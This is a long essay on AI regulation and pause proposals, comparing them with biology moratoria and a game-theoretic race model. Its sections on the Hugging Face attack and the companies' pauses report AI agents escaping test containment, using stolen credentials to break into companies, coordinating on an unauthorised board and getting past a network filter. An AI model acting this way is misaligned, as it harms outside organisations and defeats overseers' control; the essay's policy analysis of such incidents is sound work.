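Dietterich and Horvitz thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of algorithms. They still wanted research on it, and on any other way people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and distant. They warned that a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks" if someone gave it access to financial markets, weapons or machines that make biological molecules. They proposed more research and, if it revealed a significant risk, better safety practices, and they expected computer scientists to take the lead.

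Rules on how AI is used leave a gap, because a system can do harm before anyone sells or operates it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Etzioni's rules would have covered part of this. He wanted AI to obey the same laws as its operator, including those against breaking into other companies' computers, so OpenAI could not have blamed the agents. But his rules would have applied only after the break-in, and they did not require a laboratory to contain its systems properly.

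In summer 2017, Oren Etzioni and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that futuristic fears did not justify regulating AI development as a whole. A reply in the same magazine, *Eyes on AI*, agreed but argued that someone should still monitor scientific discoveries. Monitoring would be cheaper than licensing and would give officials some warning, but it would not by itself let them stop anything.

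Etzioni has stayed focused on how AI is used. *Should AI Technology Be Regulated*, his 2018 contribution to a debate in a computing magazine, offers guidelines for regulating applications but warns that regulation is blunt, slow and easy for politicians to distort. In 2023 he told the *New York Times* that "hypothetical" was a polite word for his view of talk about existential risk. In 2024 he launched a non-profit service to detect fake political videos.

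### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have closed some of this gap. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

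Andrew Ng thought the bill made a basic mistake by regulating a technology instead of its applications. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which someone can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that the motor's maker cannot prevent every misuse, so the law should apply to the bomb. This is a good argument about misuse, but it does not address the case where a model, unlike a motor, causes trouble before anyone has built an application with it.

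Meta, where Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist, was giving away models that anyone could download and modify. LeCun argued that companies would stop releasing such models if the law made developers responsible for what strangers did with them. This would hurt the start-ups and university researchers who depended on the models, he argued, but not Meta. The $100 million threshold did not resolve this problem, because a small company exempt from the law could still lose the large model it built on.

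Musk, by contrast, wrote that August that the bill was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it, although his company, xAI, was building models large enough to fall under it. Russell, Hinton and Bengio also supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic had asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One change removed a planned state agency for frontier models. Another largely prevented the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices until harm had occurred or was imminent, which moved the bill closer to ex post regulation.

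The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting, an objection close to Ng's view. He also thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That reason would support a broader law, covering more of the companies LeCun wanted to protect. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53.

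### Overriding the states

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption in the United States. Technology companies have a reasonable case for it. A developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. Filling out fifty states' reporting forms would also cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one.

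In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters called this a moratorium, though it would have paused regulation, not research. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt when AI was changing so quickly. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

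Ng was disappointed, and wrote in his newsletter that lobbyists are most likely to push through anticompetitive rules when a technology is new and poorly understood. In 2015 he had thought the danger too distant to work on. By 2025 he was making a more political argument for delaying regulation, one that does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. The argument also applies to preemption, since lobbyists can exploit the same ignorance to get rid of a useful law.

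Republicans tried again that autumn to add a measure preempting state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and told officials to draft a federal law to override them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order depended on judges and Congress to have much effect.

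California, New York and Illinois kept legislating on AI in 2026. The leading companies no longer agreed on whether federal law should preempt state laws. OpenAI supported state laws only until Congress acted, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted states to stay free to set stricter rules in most areas after that. With Democrats about to control Congress, a preemption bill will probably need to include federal safety rules to pass.

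### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

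An agreement like this costs the companies little and is quick to change, which is what Thierer wanted from the informal arrangements he calls "soft law". But a company can drop it when keeping it becomes expensive. Scherer's certification was voluntary too, but a company that refused it would have faced strict liability. A company that abandons the accord risks only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The auditor may find that a company has broken its own rules, but the accord gives no official the power to act on that finding.

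### Regulatory capture

The people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it, so relying on them to write the rules risks regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors. For example, an annual safety audit costing $2 million would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $20 billion a year, but 20% at a start-up with $10 million. The Conversation's *Does regulating artificial intelligence save humanity or just stifle innovation* made this point in October 2017, suggesting that large companies might benefit most from Musk's proposals. Thierer and his co-authors warned that a new body to inspect algorithms could itself fall under the influence of private interests.

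After Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing in 2023, critics accused AI companies and their leaders of acting out of self-interest. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that October that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of the same thing. The accusers also had interests at stake. LeCun's employer was giving its models away to compete with OpenAI, and Ng ran a fund that built AI start-ups.

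There is good evidence that AI companies try to shape the law. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. This position conflicted with Altman's public calls for regulation. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of a new political group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

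Most of this evidence shows companies trying to weaken rules rather than using strict ones to exclude small rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although they were among the companies best able to afford compliance. The bill also exempted developers who spent less than $100 million on a model. If the three companies had mainly wanted to burden start-ups, they would have had little reason to oppose it so hard, unless they expected something more favourable from Congress. OpenAI's opposition came only fifteen months after Altman had proposed licences, although the bill did not require them.

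Stuart Russell thinks the industry's influence has mostly delayed regulation. According to Fortune (2023), he said technology companies had hampered regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens". If he is right, leaving AI unregulated also serves the industry's interests.

A company's motive does not determine whether its proposal is good. Revenue thresholds such as California's $500 million spare most start-ups the cost of audits, whoever suggested them, but they do not resolve LeCun's worry about open models. Licensing poses a greater risk to competition than auditing does, because officials can keep a competitor out altogether by refusing it a licence.

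## The case for a moratorium and the precedents from biology

The main argument for a moratorium is that halting dangerous work gives safety research time to catch up. It applies when a technology is improving faster than people learn to make it safe and the first serious accident may be irreversible. A moratorium helps only if enough people stop and can learn what they need to know without doing the halted work. Biologists had tried moratoriums more than once by 2015, and that year they were debating another.

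### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, to genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into living *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he postponed further work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance.

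Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues, including James Watson, published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before using DNA from animals themselves.

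The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The letter that began the moratorium also proposed a way to decide how to end it. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write safety guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

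Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter, and many scientists protested. Yet the National Library of Medicine and Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) both report that everyone complied. Berg was judging his own initiative. Complying was also fairly easy, because the moratorium lasted only seven months for most of the work.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the scientists agreed most experiments should resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The required precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench, for the safest experiments, to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out, for the most dangerous. Riskier work also required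 bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists kept the moratorium for a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. One category required bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the lab. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. Congress passed none of the laws on the research that politicians proposed in the 1970s. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance in 1977, although the National Library of Medicine writes that none of the proposed federal, state and local laws passed.

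The dangers turned out to be minimal. Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without any documented hazard to public health. The case is good evidence that scientists will stop briefly when respected colleagues ask them to, but because the danger was so small, it doesn't show that a moratorium can contain a real one.

Berg doubted that the same method would work on later controversies such as embryonic stem cells, where economic interests and irreconcilable values got in the way. Economic interests existed in the 1970s too. Stanford applied for a patent on the gene-splicing method of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in November 1974, during a moratorium that both men had signed, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But in 1974 no company was selling a product that a delay would hurt. Some scientists also resented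 the caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at a 1973 meeting that people trying to control cancer should accept some risk.

### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, when some governments had written rules for the research (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

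The US government imposed the next pause in 2014. That year federal laboratories sent out live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. The accidents made people doubt that laboratories could safely handle an engineered virus, though none had involved one. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, the White House also called for a pause in relevant work that already had federal money.

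The head of a funding agency could make an exception if a project was urgently necessary for public health or national security. For other projects, the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. Officials commissioned a risk-benefit analysis, two symposia and advice from an expert board, and the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

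The new policy kept a structure that Epstein traces to the 2013 rules for H5N1 research. In this structure, a definition determines which projects need extra scrutiny, each of those projects must satisfy a list of principles, and officials above the funding agency review it. Epstein thinks the most important principle in the 2013 rules is that the virus must be one that could plausibly arise in nature. Research on a virus that would never otherwise exist has little benefit, because the only likely source of an outbreak is the research itself.

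The dispute over whether the pause held is partly about what it covered. The NIH soon let several projects continue. In 2016 it also decided that the pause did not cover a grant for bat coronavirus research, some of which took place in Wuhan. Critics in Congress later argued that the pause did cover the grant. The term "gain-of-function" can mean any new property in an organism, and Epstein writes that this ambiguity complicated policy for the next decade. The pause also applied only to federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could legally have continued the same experiments.

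### Heritable gene editing

By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen point. If doctors edit an embryo and it becomes a child, the child can pass the change on to its descendants. In March 2015 a group of scientists and lawyers, including Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, wrote in *Science* to urge people not to try this while society discussed it. Another group, writing in *Nature*, called for a moratorium that would also cover laboratory work on human embryos.

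A UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium the same year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. Chinese researchers reported editing a human embryo that could not have developed into a baby. Scientists from several countries met in Washington in December. *Trust in Science* notes that private discussions came first, then a published letter, then a conference, as in the 1970s.

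The Washington meeting's organisers thought laboratory research should continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They had no power to enforce this, and each country had its own rules. *What is genomic medicine?* notes that both China and the United Kingdom allowed researchers to edit embryos in the laboratory but not to implant them.

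On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because the girls' father had the virus. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that experts immediately rejected this justification, since doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his children without editing genes. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, a punishment that may deter others but came after the children had been born.

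The organisers of a second summit, which opened in Hong Kong that same week, said that the risks were still too great for clinical trials but that it was time to define a responsible path towards them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others then called in *Nature* for a moratorium. They evidently did not think the existing statements amounted to one. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of “Othering”* criticises these international statements for having no legal force and relying on scientists' good faith.

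One scientist is known to have broken the consensus in its first three years, which is a fairly good record for a voluntary rule. That record would be acceptable for some technologies, but not for the superintelligence Bostrom describes, because a single violation might cause a catastrophe.

### Whether AI research in 2015 could have stopped the same way

The table compares the conditions in biology with those in AI.

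| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Heritable gene editing, 2015 | AI research, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What had to stop | Two types of experiment | Projects likely to make certain viruses more dangerous | Pregnancies from edited embryos | No agreed act |
| Who could apply pressure | The NIH, through grants | US agencies, through grants | National regulators, where rules existed | Mainly the companies doing the work |
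| What would let work resume | Agreed containment rules | A new government policy | Evidence of safety and broad agreement in society | No agreed test |
| Result | Full compliance for seven months | More than three years without new funding, with exceptions | Births in 2018 | No moratorium |

Biologists in 1974 knew beforehand whether an experiment would put a toxin gene into a bacterium, but AI researchers in 2015 had no comparable way to tell whether an experiment was a step towards a superhuman machine. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that mattered most for today's chatbots. They were working on translation, which would not have been on a list of dangerous experiments.

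Funding was an even bigger difference between biology and AI. The NIH could control most recombinant DNA research because it funded that work, but Google, Facebook and Baidu paid for much of the leading AI research themselves. A government that copied the 2014 funding pause would have stopped research in university laboratories but not at these companies.

The biologists also had a fairly clear way to resume. They could breed weaker bacteria and measure how many survived outside the laboratory. Nobody in 2015 could have run a similar test on a future AI, and if Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, good behaviour in a test would not have proved the AI safe. A moratorium until AI was safe might therefore have lasted decades, with far greater losses than those from postponing experiments for seven months.

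In 1974 the people doing the experiments asked for the halt themselves, which Berg thought was the main reason the public trusted them. AI researchers were much less alarmed in 2015. Their best-known requests that year, for safety research in January and a ban on autonomous weapons in July, were much narrower than a general moratorium. Russell, one of the most worried, had written in 2014 that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

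In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with AI that can do whatever people can. They generally supported regulation, though they expected great difficulties and were unsure which kind would work best. Countries had regulated many technologies internationally, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not consider relinquishment, which Joy had proposed in 2000, to be viable. It had the same problems as regulation, but worse, and nobody had ever permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

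In 1974, biologists paused two types of recombinant DNA experiment for a few months but did not give up the technology. The best case for a moratorium on AI in 2015 would have been for a similarly narrow and short one, but nobody knew enough to say what it should cover.

### The six-month letter

People have since used "pause" to mean several things. A stop ends a kind of work for a set time or for good. A conditional stop lasts until someone meets a condition, or begins only if a danger appears. A slowdown lets the work continue at a lower rate. All three can delay a dangerous system, but a regulator enforcing a stop has to detect forbidden work, one enforcing a conditional stop also has to judge whether the condition has been met, and one enforcing a slowdown needs a way to measure progress.

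The first widely supported call for AI companies to stop came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, FLI asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The companies were to use the time to develop shared safety rules that independent experts could audit. FLI also called for regulators, public money for safety research, and tracking of large amounts of computing power.

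More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that played down the danger in 2009, also signed. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. A pause for the leading developers would have helped him catch up, though that does not make the letter wrong.

Yudkowsky objected that six months was far too short. He expected making AI safe to take decades and wanted an indefinite stop. Timnit Gebru, who researches the social harms of AI, was among those who complained that the letter distracted people from problems existing systems already caused. Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve anything. Some critics called the request unenforceable, which was true of its voluntary part.

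Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He had a point, since "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet. FLI suggested using the amount of computation instead. Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". If so, a six-month halt might have disrupted his company's work less than one would expect from the debate over it.

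Amodei raised a more fundamental objection in September 2026, when he explained why he thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he thought studying them to prevent later dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The comparison applies even more strongly to 2015, when the best-known system played Atari games.

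His objection applies to technical research, but the letter's supporters also wanted to give governments time. A legislature can set up an inspectorate or write reporting rules without a deceptive model to examine. The objection is also partly an argument for waiting until models are dangerous enough to study, and waiting that long leaves less room for error.

None of the leading companies agreed to the pause. They spent heavily on computers to train larger models instead, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some observers say the letter got governments to take the subject more seriously, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

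### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, FLI asked for something quite different, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely and controllably. Bengio and Hinton signed the statement, as did Wozniak, who had said ten years earlier that he no longer feared intelligent machines. Other signatories included the businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

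The 2023 letter would have stopped a range of training for a limited time. The 2025 statement called for a stop with no end date until two conditions were met, but it covered only one kind of system, so companies could still have trained better chatbots. The conditions closely resemble those the gene-editing summit had set ten years before. Such a stop is harder to apply to AI, because a doctor knows when she is implanting an edited embryo, but a company may not know before training whether a model will exceed people in nearly all fields. To stop a project in time, an authority would need a threshold well below superintelligence, and the statement did not propose one.

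The statement's conditions also don't specify which scientists must agree or how to measure public support. That is normal for a short statement meant to attract many signatories, but a law would have to specify both.

In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar introduced theirs in the US Congress. Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law without the government's support. No country has yet enacted such a ban.

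### Anthropic's earlier promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. The pledge applied whether or not competitors did the same.

Anthropic removed its pause commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The new policy relied more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

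The change was honest in one respect, since a promise that a company does not expect to keep is worth little. But it also removed the commitment when it would have mattered most, with rivals close behind. A company with a large lead can pause with little risk even without a pledge.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, the companies had more than competition to worry about. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its systems were responsible.

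METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Around 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored them worked. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

KTVU lists several more such failures disclosed over the next two months. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta said that its Muse model had hacked a company after an outside tester's error gave it access to the internet, and Google admitted that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. In most of these cases the developers had told the models to hack as part of a test, so the incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of models turning hostile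 by themselves. They still count against any plan that relies on testing dangerous systems in a closed environment.

### The companies' pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India, and said it would resume only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

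Anthropic paused some training over the summer too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Axios adds that neither company was stopping altogether and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

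These were conditional stops, and they show that a frontier company can halt a training run when it wants to. But in 2026 each company set its own conditions and decided when it had met them, whereas under the biologists' moratorium an international meeting attended by reporters decided in 1975 which experiments could resume.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI signed it, and both companies endorsed it.

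This was the closest parallel in AI yet to the 1974 letter, because the people raising the alarm were doing the work themselves. AI also met some of the other conditions better than it had in 2015. A large training run is easier to identify than a step towards intelligence in general, and a handful of companies perform nearly all such runs. But the biologists postponed their own experiments in the same letter that asked others to do so, while the AI employees asked for a mechanism that could slow their work later, and most of them continued working in the meantime.

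### Pacing

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind since 2023. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a large group of agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast. He also argued that companies could now make good use of extra time, because current models show many of the faults that researchers want to study.

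He proposed three steps. First, companies would let in independent evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. He expected some forms of coordination between companies to need government support for legal reasons. Because his plan was to slow development, it could not guarantee that any particular system would never be built.

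Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in the 30 November essay that set out his principles for legislation. He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

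The delay conditionally stops one stage of one model's training, within a general policy of slowing down. Anthropic used it to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Security work is a good use of a delay because a company can do much of it without training anything. Alignment work is harder to judge, and Anthropic has not published a measure that outsiders could use to judge when it has done enough.

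*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay, in a prospectus dated 26 October that said it was postponing pretraining "for more than a month". The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun to admit, could also check the dates if they see what employees see.

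The same critic notes that Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November. The delay will not affect customers until Anthropic would have released the model it has not yet begun to train.

Berg gave economic self-interest as one reason for doubting that the Asilomar method would work again, and Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a share offering less than two weeks before it announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The six-week wait clearly did not frighten investors, though the rise does not prove that they approved of it, because index funds were also buying the stock. Amodei still called the wait substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

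## Whether one side can stop while others continue

If the most careful AI company stops work while its competitors continue, one of them may build the first very capable system. The pause would then have made people less safe. This race objection applies to countries as well as companies. Etzioni relied on it in 2017 when he warned that China would overtake the United States, as did Anthropic in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

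The objection to stopping alone fails if competitors would stop too, if they could not get much further without copying the leader, or if they are just as careful. A company is badly placed to judge how careful its competitors are, because developers usually think they are more responsible than their rivals and cannot all be right.

### Altman's reply

In the 2015 post that set out his scheme, Altman acknowledged a worry that regulation would slow American progress and "ensure that SMI gets developed somewhere else first". He did not think "a little bit of regulation" would outweigh American companies' huge head start and concentration of talent. He also wanted every other government to adopt similar rules, which would have left developers no country where they could avoid them.

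Altman's reply works for light rules like his. A company that is two years ahead can spend a few weeks showing regulators what its systems can do, but it cannot stop for ten years and expect to stay ahead. His reasoning therefore does not support a national moratorium. It also gets weaker as the lead shrinks, and he did not say how long he thought the lead was.

### The order in which technologies arrive

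Nick Bostrom has a more general reason to doubt that one country can prevent a technology by giving it up. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines his conjecture as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development continues. If that is right and superintelligence is physically possible, a country that stops working on it affects only who builds it and when.

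The conjecture is weaker than it sounds. It does not predict that development will continue, so it is compatible with a lasting worldwide halt. "Eventually" could also mean in a thousand years. No observation could refute the conjecture while research continues, because a technology that nobody has built yet may still be built later.

It also leaves open the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's alternative to relinquishment, differential technological development, tries to change that order by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. Suppose that superintelligence would arrive in 2050 and a reliable way to control it in 2055. The control method could come first if people found it six years sooner, delayed superintelligence by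 six years, or did three years of each.

Publishing safety research partly answers the race objection. A company that cannot make anyone else stop can still do this research and publish it, and its least careful competitor can then use the results.

But it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Researchers developed ways to train a model on people's ratings of its answers partly to make AI follow human wishes. The same method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money for larger models. Customers also pay more readily for a capable system than for a safe one. Nielsen treats this as the central difficulty and asks how a liberal society could align its institutions, including the market, with differential development.

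### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each one can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
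- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1.

A team's score is its skill *c* minus its level of safety *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than the speed a team can gain by cutting corners.

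Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. The case of two teams that know each other's capabilities is the easiest to work through. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its level of safety *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. If it does that, its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

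*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it chooses total safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning this way would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

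The formula supports the race objection, because a team's lead is what allows it to take precautions. If a pause halved the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 80% to 90%. Halving the enmity instead would lower it to 60%, so in this example better relations between the teams reduce the risk by more than the lost lead raises it. The reason the lead shrinks also matters. In the model, a lead is useful because the leader can give up speed to take precautions, so a leader that merely stands still wastes it.

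Armstrong and colleagues also compared the chances of disaster when teams know more or less about one another. Their formulas give the following chances when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
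| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

The three researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to hurry. This would count against publishing capability scores, as OpenAI did in November 2026, but not in the same way against inspections. Teams in the model may learn about capabilities but never see how safe a rival is, so the model cannot show what would happen if an inspector confirmed that a competitor was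 taking precautions.

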